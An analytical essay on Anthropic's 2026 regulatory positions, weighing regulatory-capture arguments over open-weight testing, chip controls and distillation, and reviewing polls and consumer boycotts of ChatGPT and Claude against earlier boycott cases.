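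This difference reflects a real difference in risk. If a test misses a danger and someone discovers it a month later, the maker of a closed model can switch the model off that day, but copies of an open-weight model will remain in circulation for as long as anyone wants them. Anthropic gave much the same reasons in July for thinking open weights may be riskier.

Mandatory testing would also give closed-model companies a commercial advantage, possibly a large one. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* cites a study by the UK AI Security Institute, which found open-weight models only a few months behind the frontier in cybersecurity. At present, a company that sells a new cybersecurity ability can expect a nearly free version within months. Mandatory testing might delay the free version until defences had improved, perhaps for years, while closed-model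 companies went on charging for theirs. That delay could be worth far more to Anthropic than any saving on compliance.

Since safety and profit favour the same policy here, the details of a test matter more than its purpose. One such detail is whether the evaluator counts help that people can already get elsewhere. The definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 leaves out information publicly available in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". If a release test used this wording, a company could not defend its open model by showing that a competitor's published model already gave out the same information. Anthropic recommends a definition in line with California's.

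The safety argument for the California wording is that, without it, each new open model could be slightly more dangerous than the last, and its maker could always say that it added almost no danger. But the wording clearly favours closed models. The July version of the FRONTIER Act was more favourable to open ones. It counted only assistance that was "not otherwise publicly available", and its test included whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, so the maker of an open model could point to everyone who would use it for research or run it cheaply.

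A fair test should also scrutinize the safeguards on closed models, because users find ways around filters and thieves can steal weights. An evaluator who simply trusted a company's safeguards would exaggerate the difference between open and closed models. Anthropic's plan includes security requirements and outside evaluators with access to its most capable models. Whether those evaluators would be thorough enough depends on who chooses and pays them.

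Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would have to take part. If it refused, American companies might have to withhold open models while people everywhere could still download Chinese ones of similar ability. The public would be little safer. Anthropic would still face cheap Chinese competition, and the main losers would be American companies that publish their models' weights.

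None of this proves that Anthropic designed the proposal to suppress open models. The Washington Examiner quotes Amodei telling senators that open-source AI was "going down a very dangerous path", but that is evidence of fear as much as of greed. Anthropic's research with AE Studio on safer open models is evidence against an intent to suppress them, since success would make them easier to approve. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, a critic can show that the company would benefit and that it is lobbying for the rule, but not that the rule departs from the public interest. Whether it does depends on how dangerous the next open models are, which the tests are meant to measure.

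### Approval, speed limits and industry bodies

The MONITOR Act's approval requirement comes closest to the licensing system that critics fear. Hashim and colleagues observe that it would in effect put the Trump administration's existing approach into law. A clear statute might be easier on new companies than an informal system in which access to officials counts. But the government would decide who could enter the frontier market, and Stigler thought this power over entry was what industries most wanted. The requirement's effect on competition would depend on how lawmakers defined an advanced model.

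The SAFE AI Act looks less favourable to the leading companies. Under the outline published on 19 November in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), they would have to admit government evaluators and would be liable for some unintended actions by their models. A company that wanted protection from competitors would have to accept a great deal of intrusion to get it. The July FRONTIER Act is the best of the federal texts for smaller competitors, because it reserves continuous outside assessment for companies, including Anthropic, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending.

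Limits on speed have a less obvious effect. Amodei argues that slowing only the best models would help challengers, including those with open weights. At first it would, because challengers could keep catching up while the leaders were held at the limit. But a challenger that reached the limit would have to slow down too, so it could match the leaders but not overtake them, at least in raw capability. The leaders would lose their technical advantage, but they would keep their customers and would not need to spend as much on racing each other. This arrangement would have some features of a cartel, even if every company entered it out of honest fear.

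A speed limit may still be right despite that danger, since safety may require a slower race. Because of the danger, though, the government should set and review the limit instead of leaving it to the companies. Congress has started more cautiously. One bill that responds directly to *Pacing the Frontier* would have CAISI monitor how far AI systems can develop their successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

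In his August post, Amodei also endorsed a proposal by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis for a body like FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. This comes closer than anything else Anthropic supports to the arrangement Stigler warned about. Established companies would pay for the body and supply much of its expertise, and they could write standards that suited their own products. Seats for open-model companies and start-ups would reduce this risk, as would a government supervisor willing to overrule the members. Without such protections, a customer who worries about capture has more reason to object to this proposal than to SB 53.

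### Chip controls and distillation

Anthropic also asks for tighter controls on the sale of advanced chips to China. These controls don't exempt small companies, and they put no new duty on Anthropic. They reduce Nvidia's sales and Chinese AI companies' access to computing power. Many of Anthropic's cheapest competitors are Chinese companies that publish open-weight models, so the controls probably help Anthropic's business more directly than any safety law in the table.

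The evidence that Anthropic captured this policy is nevertheless weak. The US government introduced broad controls on AI chips in October 2022, before Anthropic had released its first Claude model. Politicians with no stake in the company have supported the controls on national security grounds. In October 2025 Amodei said that Anthropic had given up significant revenue by refusing to sell AI services to companies under Chinese control. That refusal fits his stated fear of China better than it fits a plan to make money.

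It is harder to tell whether the controls work. Critics cited by The Decoder say they mainly encourage China to build its own chip industry. If they are right, the controls would have protected Anthropic from some competition for a few years but done little for American security. A customer can think the policy is bad, and resent Anthropic's support for it, without believing that the company made up the danger.

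Of the proposed rules, action against distillation would most clearly benefit Anthropic, which says that competitors are copying its models. Copyright similarly benefits publishers, but it can also help the public by giving people a reason to write books. Protecting expensive models from copying may also give companies more reason to pay for new ones. But restrictions could hurt customers who get cheaper models through distillation and start-ups that use the technique for ordinary work.

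In its June plan, Anthropic asks for fairly little on distillation. Covered companies would monitor for distillation attacks and have channels for reporting them to the agency and to each other. In its July statement, Anthropic went further and called for policies to deter "industrial-scale" operations, which it linked to the Chinese state. The signatories of the open-weights letter also accepted targeted remedies, so the argument is mostly about how lawmakers would define the offence. An American start-up that trains a small model on a few thousand of Claude's answers may threaten Anthropic's sales, though it doesn't threaten national security. That start-up would break a ban on training with another company's outputs, but not a narrower law against mass copying through fraudulent accounts.

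## What the public thinks of AI rules, and whether the companies' quarrel changes it

Dario Amodei wrote in his August post on X, as Kahn reported, that people outside Silicon Valley see regulation as a limit on corporate power that benefits "ordinary people". American surveys mostly support his claim, but they also show that people distrust the companies proposing the rules and that about half of Americans have not heard of Anthropic.

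### Support for rules and testing

*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 80% of adults in a spring 2025 Gallup survey wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. The other option was to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules.

Pollsters who asked other questions in 2026 also found large majorities. YouGov (2026) asked whether AI needed more regulation or less. Verasight, in its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), asked about outside review of powerful models and a government power to block them. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and an AP-NORC survey, described by Labow (2026) in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, come from the same week in September. Navigator Research, a progressive polling group, reported its results in *More Anxious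 than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Survey | Date and sample | Question | Result | By party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup (Vigers and Lall) | Spring 2025, US adults | Keep safety and data security rules, or develop AI as quickly as possible? | 80% keep rules, 9% speed | Democrats 88%, Republicans and independents 79% for rules |
| YouGov | 31 March–2 April 2026, 1,099 adult citizens | Should AI be more or less regulated? | 75% more, 9% no change, 4% less | Not given |
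| Verasight | 18–19 June 2026, 1,690 adults | Require independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment? | 89% support | Not given |
| Verasight | The same | Let the federal government block a system "found to pose a risk"? | 81% support | Not given |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September 2026, 1,202 adults | Require independent safety standards, even if AI development slows? | 86% support, 9% oppose | Not given |
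| AP-NORC (Labow) | 24–28 September 2026, 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too quickly, too slowly or at the right pace? | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly | Democrats 76%, Republicans 54% too quickly |
| Navigator Research | Early October 2026 | More or less regulation of AI? | 66% more, 12% less | Democrats 74%, Republicans 61%, independents 56% for more |

Some of these figures would be lower if the pollsters had offered other answers. Verasight didn't let people say they were unsure about the rules, whereas 11% of YouGov's respondents said they were unsure. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of general attitudes to AI and found that many people choose a middle answer when pollsters offer one. In all five, more Americans were still negative than positive.

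The two September polls show how much the results depend on the question asked. AP-NORC found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly. When Quinnipiac asked what AI companies should do, 77% wanted them to slow down or to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems.

Most Republicans support AI rules, though by a smaller majority than Democrats. The gap between the parties was 9 points in Gallup's survey and 13 in Navigator's, compared with 22 on AP-NORC's question about the pace of AI, so Republicans may accept rules more readily than a slowdown. AP-NORC also found that similar shares of both parties wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control.

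Most people want testing to be compulsory. According to the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), voters preferred mandatory over voluntary review of the most capable models by nearly three to one. The institute favours regulation, and one of its published questions on testing (AIPI, 2026) mentions cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, which probably made testing sound more necessary. But Verasight found 89% support for outside review before asking respondents about weapons. In July, voters in political battlegrounds also backed a federal AI agency and a government-designed safety test, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*.

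In Gallup's survey, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, while 48% wanted the government to do it and 37% wanted each company to. That fits Anthropic's June plan, which relies on outside evaluators. Public support is harder to claim for the draft bill that Anthropic was circulating by October. The 81% in Verasight's survey wanted the government to be able to block any system "found to pose a risk", but the draft would have allowed that only when a catastrophe was imminent.

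None of the questions in the table mentions open-weight models, the issue on which Anthropic's critics have their strongest case. Someone can want independent testing without knowing that it might stop more open models than closed ones. The polls also don't show how people would weigh safety against competition with China. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, but Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) noted that it was unclear how they ranked that against safety.

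Polls of the general public may also be a poor guide to the views of software developers, who have been among Anthropic's loudest critics. Navigator found that 62% of frequent AI users wanted more regulation, close to the 66% of all respondents, but most of those users don't write software for a living. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for software developers, surveyed about 49,000 of them in 2025. It found that 84% used or planned to use AI tools, and that more distrusted the tools' accuracy (46%) than trusted it (33%). These figures don't measure developers' views of AI laws such as SB 53.

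### Trust in the companies that propose rules

Verasight asked people why AI companies had proposed regulations for their own industry. The largest group, 43%, thought the companies mainly wanted to help themselves by favouring established players and blocking competition. Only 9% thought the companies mainly wanted to protect the public, 15% saw both motives equally, and 33% weren't sure. The answer options described regulatory capture, so some people may have first encountered the idea in the survey itself.

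Most people who suspected the companies' motives still supported independent review before release. About 12% of Verasight's sample opposed it. Even if all of them were suspicious, another 31% of the sample were suspicious and supported the review, which is more than seven in ten of the suspicious. So a customer who rejects pre-release testing because Anthropic would profit from it reasons differently from most people who share that suspicion.

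In Gallup's survey, only 16% thought each AI company should write its own rules, although 53% liked the idea of companies agreeing on shared ones. When Navigator let people pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts, 33% a new federal agency and 21% AI companies. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

### How well people know Anthropic

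*What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) reports a survey of 2,187 registered voters in March 2026, during the Pentagon dispute. Respondents picked the companies they had heard of from a list. Only 1.8% claimed to know Moros, an invented company, so not many people were ticking names at random. Axios (2026) published a reputation ranking of 100 highly visible companies in May, and Agile Brand Guide's *ChatGPT leads U.S. AI brand rankings, while Gemini shows momentum* (2026) gives YouGov's August figures on which AI tool people prefer.

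| Measure | Anthropic or Claude | OpenAI or ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Registered voters who had heard of the company, March (Alvarez and colleagues) | 47% | 74% |
| Adults who had heard of the product, June (Verasight) | 51% | 90% |
| Used it in the past 30 days, among adults who knew at least one AI tool, June (Verasight) | 9% | 45% |
| Preferred it, among recent users of generative AI, August (Agile Brand Guide) | 6.1% | 33.7% |
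| Reputation rank, May (Axios) | 15th | 68th |

Anthropic is much less well known than OpenAI but has a better reputation. Part of the difference in reputation may be because a broader public knows OpenAI. Awareness of Anthropic was 20 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, and 26 points higher among people with postgraduate degrees than among those with a high school education or less.

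In April, 50% of adults were not familiar with Amodei, 12% viewed him favourably and 13% unfavourably, according to Verasight's *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026).

### Whether the disputes of 2026 changed opinions

The Pentagon dispute produced the clearest opinions about Anthropic. On 25 February, the day before the company refused the Pentagon's terms, a poll published by ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, found that half of those aware of the dispute considered penalising the company an overreach. Change Research surveyed 1,541 voters from 8 to 12 March for *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026). After reading a description of the dispute, 47% sided with Anthropic and 31% with Secretary Hegseth. Democrats backed Anthropic by 78% to 4%, and Republicans backed Hegseth by 62% to 14%.

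That sharp division did not appear in the reputation ranking in May, where Anthropic's scores among Republicans and Democrats differed by only one point. OpenAI's differed by 12, and Republicans rated it higher. Many Republicans who took Hegseth's side when a pollster described the dispute may not have thought about it when rating Anthropic.

The ranking can't show whether Anthropic's reputation improved after February, because 2026 was the first year Harris included the company (Washington Times, 2026). Digiday reported that Pulsar, which tracks online posts, already scored Anthropic higher than OpenAI for positive talk before OpenAI signed its deal, at 61.2 out of 100 to 55.5, and that Anthropic gained further afterwards. But people who post about AI companies are not a random sample of the public.

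In June, a week after the government's order took Fable 5 offline, Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether "the model" was safe. On this question the government led Anthropic by 30% to 14%, while 56% said they didn't know enough to have an opinion. The March and June results are compatible, since someone can support a company's right to refuse military uses without wanting it to judge the safety of its own product.

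After the July quarrel over open weights, a CNBC and Generation Lab survey found that more than three in four Americans aged 18 to 34 did not trust Amodei to act responsibly with AI. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) puts distrust of Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg at about 70% each. If young adults knew Amodei no better than adults in general did in April, many of them were expressing distrust of AI executives as a group. One round of a survey can't show whether the quarrel made them more suspicious. The leak of Anthropic's draft bill in October upset safety advocates, but it probably didn't affect the large part of the public that barely knows the company.

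### How an experiment could isolate a company's stance

Opinions about the Pentagon dispute don't show whether support for AI laws makes people trust a company more. An experiment could describe the same company to everyone, but tell one randomly assigned group that it supports mandatory testing, a second that it opposes it, and a third nothing about its position. Researchers could then ask how much people trust the company and let them choose a free month of its product or a competitor's. Because the groups would be random, differences between them would measure the effect of the stance.

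In June, Verasight ran a similar experiment to test the effect of a politician's name. Half of its sample read that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed making AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a public fund, and the other half read that "a Senator" had. Support was 64% with the name and 69% without it, but with about 850 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance.

What people say would earn their trust is weaker evidence. In Morning Consult's *Why Consumer AI’s Adoption Story Has Outrun Its Reputation*, safety guardrails ranked first among measures that would increase consumers' trust, at 44%, just ahead of more user control (41%) and better accuracy (40%). But people may have been thinking of guardrails in the product, which a company can install while lobbying against safety laws.

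### Rival explanations of public distrust

The investor Gavin Baker blames Amodei for contributing to the public's negative view of AI. He worries that this view is making business difficult for AI companies and could make America lose its lead, and he wants Amodei to present AI more positively. In *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, Gioino (2026) similarly argues from airline marketing that a company can do more harm by raising a fear about itself than by staying silent.

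Amodei calls the problem "a crisis of trust" and doesn't think warnings from AI leaders are the main cause. He thinks the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, is that they haven't delivered on their big promises to benefit the world. He thinks they can win back trust only by doing things such as curing cancer, and that "a glitzy marketing campaign" won't help.

Both men have a stake in their explanations. Amodei's gives him no reason to stop warning people, and an investor in AI benefits when the public likes the technology.

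The timing of the change in opinion doesn't fit either explanation well. The share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. ChatGPT came out just before that period, and in May 2023 Altman, Amodei and hundreds of others signed a statement comparing AI's danger to that of pandemics and nuclear war. Either event could have caused the rise. But Roser gives the same 52% for Pew's recent survey, after three more years of warnings and undelivered promises.

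Other surveys do show opinion shifting later. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll from March 2026 in which 55% of people said AI would do them more harm than good in daily life, up 11 points in a year. Amodei had warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years, and Axios asserts that such predictions by executives are making Americans more apprehensive. That would support Baker. But the figure was 53% in September, after a summer in which Amodei called for binding regulation, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and more than a thousand AI workers signed *Pacing the Frontier*. If alarming news about AI steadily turned people against it, the figure should have risen over that summer.

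Over the same six months, the share of people who oppose a new data centre in their own community rose from 65% to 72%. Claims Journal links this backlash to rising electricity prices, which have little to do with Amodei's statements about bioweapons.

Surveys of what people fear don't settle whether Amodei's warnings frighten the public either. Anthropic surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found them worried mostly about concrete harms such as job loss, misinformation and crime, and more about people misusing AI than about AI "going rogue". Anthropic is an interested party, but Quinnipiac got a similar result, with 52% worried more about people using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous AI agents. These results suggest that Amodei's talk of extinction isn't what frightens people. They don't rule out an effect from his warnings about jobs, since 64% of Anthropic's respondents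 feared job losses from AI.

The difference between personal and public benefits gives some support to Amodei's explanation. Half of Verasight's sample agreed that AI had made their daily life easier, but only 41% thought it was having a positive effect on society. In Navigator's survey, 40% of frequent users were hopeful and 26% were anxious, while among people who rarely or never used AI, 11% were hopeful and 58% were anxious. Experience of useful AI may build trust, or people who already like AI may use it more.

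Some of the distrust may come from things other than AI. In Verasight's survey, 37% thought AI companies did more harm than good, compared with 51% for social media companies and 20% for banks, so people may partly be judging AI companies by their experience of earlier technology companies. Navigator also found more anxiety about AI among people who were worried about their finances or the economy (49%) than among those who were confident (29%).

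The data rule out the simplest version of Baker's complaint, that people have turned against AI because they dislike what Amodei in particular says, since half of them didn't know who he was. They could still have heard his warnings in the news and remembered them without his name. Separating the effect of those warnings from that of disappointment would again take an experiment, in which some people read an executive's warning, some read an unfulfilled promise and some read neither.

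### Why a majority for rules does not predict purchases

About two-thirds of Americans or more want stricter AI rules, but only 6% of recent AI users prefer Claude, which is made by the company most identified with regulation. If everyone who wanted more regulation bought from that company, Claude would dominate the market.

The simplest reason is that most people don't know what the companies want. About half have heard of Anthropic, so fewer than half can know its position on pre-release testing. People who do know may see no reason to choose a product on that basis, because a law would apply to every company whichever model they used. AI is also still a minor political issue for most people. In October, 21% of Navigator's respondents put it among their top five priorities for the president and Congress, up from 7% in December 2025 but far behind inflation and the cost of living at 61%.

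Distrust of AI doesn't stop people from using it. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February and described Americans as "deeply skeptical" of AI, yet about half of those surveyed used chatbots and roughly a quarter used them daily. People who use AI despite their doubts about the technology will probably also use it despite some doubts about its maker's politics.

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, whose employees mostly use whatever AI tool their employer has bought. A manager comparing suppliers may want strict AI laws but still has to justify the purchase by price, quality and security. Morning Consult's *Our Best Intel* reported that Claude use among people earning over $100,000 rose by nine points to 17%, which could reflect admiration for Anthropic or the kind of work they do.

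Even people who know a company's position and intend to act on it often don't. The psychologists Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran pooled 47 experiments in 2006 and found that a medium-to-large change in people's intentions produced only a small-to-medium change in what they did. Polls about boycotts are also skewed, because people who don't care about the issue have little reason to answer. In an Instagram poll by the student newspaper Felix after the Pentagon deal, two-thirds of respondents said the deal had pushed them to abandon ChatGPT, and two-thirds of those said they had chosen Claude, but nobody checked whether they had.

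## Do customers act on these views, and do companies respond?

The best-measured case of customers acting on an AI company's politics began on Friday 27 February 2026, when the Pentagon ended its contract with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports estimates of users' response from Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use. US uninstalls of ChatGPT's app rose by 295% on Saturday compared with the day before. Claude's US downloads rose by 37% on Friday and another 51% on Saturday, doubling in two days.

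### What the weekend's percentages mean

These percentages don't show how many people moved. A 295% rise could mean that daily uninstalls went from 1 to about 4 in every 10,000 ChatGPT users, or from 10 to about 40. Sensor Tower did not publish the usual rate, but it found that uninstalls averaged three times that rate from 28 February to 3 March. Even if the usual rate were 10 in 10,000 a day, ChatGPT would have lost an extra 80 users in every 10,000 over those four days, which is less than 1%.

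ChatGPT's US daily users fell by 13% on the Saturday, but many people use it for work or study, and fewer of them need it at the weekend. Lee found that daily app users were down by only 2% and website visits by 17% compared with 23 February. That date was a Monday, so these falls may also be partly a weekend effect.

ChatGPT's mobile audience also started out about 60 times as large as Claude's. If 1% of ChatGPT's mobile users had moved to Claude, Claude's mobile audience would have grown by about 60%.

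Deleting an app is a weak form of boycott because it doesn't cancel a paid plan or stop the person from using the website. One-star reviews rose by 775% on the Saturday, but posting one is free, and two days later the daily total was still only a little over 5,000. Payments are better evidence. Claude's revenue from in-app subscriptions rose by 28% on the Friday and 25% on the Saturday, so some of the new users cared enough, or liked the product enough, to pay.

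Most of Friday's downloads probably came before people had heard of OpenAI's deal, so those people had no reason yet to punish OpenAI. They were rewarding Anthropic or were curious about a company the president had just attacked. Google's Gemini played no part in the dispute, but its downloads rose by 9%, compared with a usual daily rise of 2%. A few people may have wanted to leave ChatGPT and not minded which app they used instead.

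### Whether Claude was rising anyway

Apptopia, another firm that estimates app use, was sceptical. The March edition of its monthly brief, *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), attributed Claude's success mostly to "product advancement and app install campaigns". Its main evidence was that Claude's churn, the share of users who stop using the app, had fallen from 55% in August 2025 to 36% in February 2026.

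The app store rankings support Apptopia's account. According to Lee, Claude was 124th in Apple's US store on 28 January. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Claude was 42nd before Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT, and in the top ten from then on. Sensor Tower's figures instead place Claude more than 20 places below first as late as 22 February. In both sets of figures, most of Claude's rise came before Anthropic lost the Pentagon contract.

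Apptopia's later briefs cover the months after the dispute. The table gives each app's share of daily US users of the main chatbot apps.

| Month in 2026 | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| January | 1.5% | 45.3% |
| February | nearly 4% | 42% |
| March | 10% | 38.7% |
| April | 13.1% | 38.1% |

The Pentagon dispute's contribution to March's jump depends on how much Claude would have grown without it. In February, when only the last two days could reflect the dispute's climax, Claude's share grew to about two and a half times its January level. Another month of growth at that rate would have brought it to 10%, the share Apptopia measured in March, and the dispute would explain none of the jump. But few products keep growing that fast. If Claude had instead gained 2.5 points, as it did in February, its share would have reached about 6.5%, and the dispute could explain the other 3.5 points.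 The dispute's actual effect was probably between these two estimates. Growth slowed sharply in April, which suggests that something unusual had sustained it in March.

ChatGPT's losses are even harder to attribute to the boycott. Its share fell by about 3.3 percentage points in March, but it had fallen by about the same amount in February. Apptopia also found that the whole US market grew slightly from February to March, so ChatGPT lost only about 3% of its daily American users that month. Its downloads rose by 8%. ChatGPT had been losing share since the previous August, mostly to Gemini.

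Many of Claude's new users kept ChatGPT as well. In January, 58% of Claude's mobile users also used ChatGPT. Apptopia reported in June that the proportion had grown since, and concluded that Claude was "not stealing consumers on mobile from ChatGPT". By then Claude had roughly 17% of the US market. Apptopia's conclusion is a bit too strong. It later compared how long people spent in ChatGPT in the 30 days before and after they downloaded a competing app. Their time in ChatGPT usually rose, but those who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time there, a reduction that uninstall figures would not show.

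Fortune's *AI's free-for-all phase may be coming to an end* (2026) treats the spike in uninstalls as a sign that brand trust matters to AI users. It does matter to some of them, but ChatGPT's total audience kept growing. The American Bazaar cites Sensor Tower's estimate that ChatGPT has more than 1.1 billion monthly users worldwide, compared with 245 million for Claude. The dispute probably helped Claude a good deal without hurting ChatGPT much.

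### What QuitGPT counted

QuitGPT, the campaign to cancel ChatGPT, gave much larger numbers. *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*, a forum post reproducing an appeal by the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman, puts the number of people joining the boycott at 700,000, and a comment below it updates this to 1.2 million. Within a week of the Pentagon deal, the campaign put the figure at 2.5 million.

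FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reports that the 2.5 million included people who had cancelled, pledged to stop using the app, or only shared the news on social media. According to TechRounder, QuitGPT called the figure an estimate based on signatures, share counts and "credible app usage data". Someone who signed the pledge and then posted about it could easily have been counted twice.

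As the number spread, reports dropped its qualifications. *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal*, in the Bangladeshi newspaper The Business Standard, repeated the claim that 2.5 million users had already left. When the campaign's figure reached four million, the newsletter article *Raving Against the Machine* described all of them as cancelling subscriptions.

The 2.5 million, taken at face value, would be about 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. If all of them had cancelled a $20-a-month plan, OpenAI would have lost $600 million a year, about 3% of its reported annualized revenue of more than $20 billion at the end of 2025. The real loss must have been far smaller, since most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing.

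A commenter on the same forum post asked whether giving up the free version would hurt OpenAI, since the company would save computing power but might lose investors' confidence. OpenAI had started showing advertisements by then, so free users were worth something to it. Bregman's appeal also relied on investors, who he thought were watching OpenAI's subscriber numbers closely. Pressure through investors seems more promising than lost fees, because a company that keeps raising billions of dollars has to look as if it is growing.

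### The summer cancellations and the third quarter

No one published figures like Sensor Tower's for July, when Santiago Valdarrama and others left Claude over Anthropic's lobbying. There is little evidence of how customers reacted to the watermark in August beyond the dozens of posts on X and Anthropic's statement, reported by Subscription Insider, that it had seen no overall rise in cancellations.

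Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so. Its statement also covered only the first days after the change became widely known, and subscribers halfway through a paid month had little reason to cancel right away. Still, it is the only evidence about the whole subscriber base, and nothing contradicts it.

Anthropic's revenue reached about $17 billion in the third quarter, which covers both episodes, but growth slowed to about 45% from 144% in the second. Cancelled subscriptions can't explain the slowdown. Another quarter of 144% growth would have brought revenue to about $28 billion, $11 billion more than Anthropic earned. To create that gap, 38 million people paying $100 a month would have had to stop paying for the entire quarter. The causes Mowshowitz suggested, which mainly concern the product, are more believable.

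A smaller boycott could have happened without leaving any trace in the accounts. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reports several facts that make Anthropic's revenue a poor instrument for detecting one:

- Five customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. They paid roughly $180 million a month each on average, so if one of them cut its use by 10%, Anthropic would lose as much as if 920,000 people dropped the $20 plan.
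- Nearly half of first-half revenue came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose own prices and sales teams affect how much Claude they sell.
- Many customers pay by usage, so revenue can rise because a company's staff gave Claude longer tasks, even while other customers leave.
- Between 5% and 7% of nine-month revenue, about $2 billion, came from customers who were breaking Anthropic's rules, some of them perhaps to distil its models. If Anthropic catches more of them, its revenue falls for a reason that has nothing to do with a boycott.

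A better test would compare customers who had more reason to object with those who had less. Anthropic could check whether cancellations rose faster in July among software developers who used open-weight models than among people who used Claude for translation. It could also ask people why they are leaving, though some who are leaving over price would give a principled reason instead.

### What happened in other boycotts

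In July 2020 the chief executive of Goya, which sells beans and other Latin American foods, praised President Trump at the White House. Opponents called for a boycott, while supporters urged people to buy Goya products. In *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (2023), Jūra Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu compared households' purchases before and after his remarks. Calls for a boycott dominated social media and the news, yet Goya's sales rose by 22%. The increase came mainly from first-time buyers in heavily Republican counties and disappeared within three weeks.

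The number of angry posts can mislead people even about whether sales rose or fell. Dozens of posts about leaving Claude could coincide with a net loss of customers, no change, or a gain among people who heard about Anthropic for the first time.

Bud Light, an American beer, fared very differently. Conservatives began boycotting it in April 2023 after Dylan Mulvaney, a transgender influencer, promoted it on Instagram. The same three researchers found in *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later* (2024) that purchases in the next three months were about 28% below those in the same months of earlier years. Sales still hadn't recovered a year later. The beer's maker put two marketing executives on leave.

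Several differences help explain why the effect on Bud Light lasted and the effect on Goya didn't. Goya's core customers mostly kept buying, while Bud Light had many conservative customers to lose. A Bud Light drinker could pick up another light beer from the same shelf at about the same price. People also drink beer with friends, who can see the label and comment on it.

Individuals who chat with an AI model can switch to another almost as easily as they can switch brands of light beer. Bregman's appeal says that switching takes ten seconds and costs essentially nothing, and Anthropic had just made it easier by letting new users import what another chatbot remembered about them. Switching is harder for businesses. The person who posted Bregman's appeal disclosed that their health organisation still used OpenAI's model in a tool for clinical decisions, with free credits from OpenAI. Replacing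 the model in a tool like that means testing the tool again.

Hardly anyone sees which chatbot a person uses, so users feel little of the social pressure that Bud Light drinkers felt. Software developers are a partial exception because they often discuss their tools, and posting a screenshot of a cancelled plan makes the decision public. Media attention was high in both March and July.

Subscriptions also differ from groceries in that they continue by default. Goya's supporters had to choose its beans again on every shopping trip, and most had stopped within three weeks. A Claude subscriber keeps paying until they cancel. This may be why Claude's gains outlasted the news coverage, though a better product would have had the same effect. Claude's continued growth in April and May looks more like people finding it useful than like a protest.

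Two cases resemble AI subscriptions more closely. The first began in January 2017, when many people deleted the app of the taxi company Uber, accusing it of trying to profit from a protest against President Trump's travel ban. When Uber went public two years later, it told investors that hundreds of thousands of customers had stopped using it within days. Uber's chief executive left the president's business advisory council within a week of the campaign's start, but his employees had also been urging him to leave.

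The other is Disney, whose ABC network took the talk-show host Jimmy Kimmel off the air in September 2025 after a threat from the head of the US communications regulator. Antenna, a firm that tracks subscriptions, estimated that the monthly cancellation rate doubled from 4% to 8% at Disney+ and from 5% to 10% at Hulu. Disney put Kimmel back on the air within a week. Actors and writers had also protested, and Disney announced a price rise that month, so neither the cancellations nor the reversal had a single cause. But subscription boycotts of this size do show up in cancellation rates, and Anthropic said it saw no change in its own rate in August.

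#### When companies concede

In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, Brayden King (2008) used newspaper reports of boycotts against American companies between 1990 and 2005. Most of the companies conceded nothing. Companies were more likely to concede when the boycott attracted a lot of media attention, and when their sales or reputation had already been declining. The success rate of all boycotts is presumably lower, because the sample includes only those that newspapers reported.

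King's findings suggest that OpenAI in March was a better target than Anthropic in July. ChatGPT had been losing American market share for months when the Pentagon deal brought it negative national news coverage. The press also criticised Anthropic heavily, but its revenue had more than doubled in the quarter before the open-weights quarrel, and a company growing that fast can ignore a good deal of criticism.

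### What Anthropic told investors

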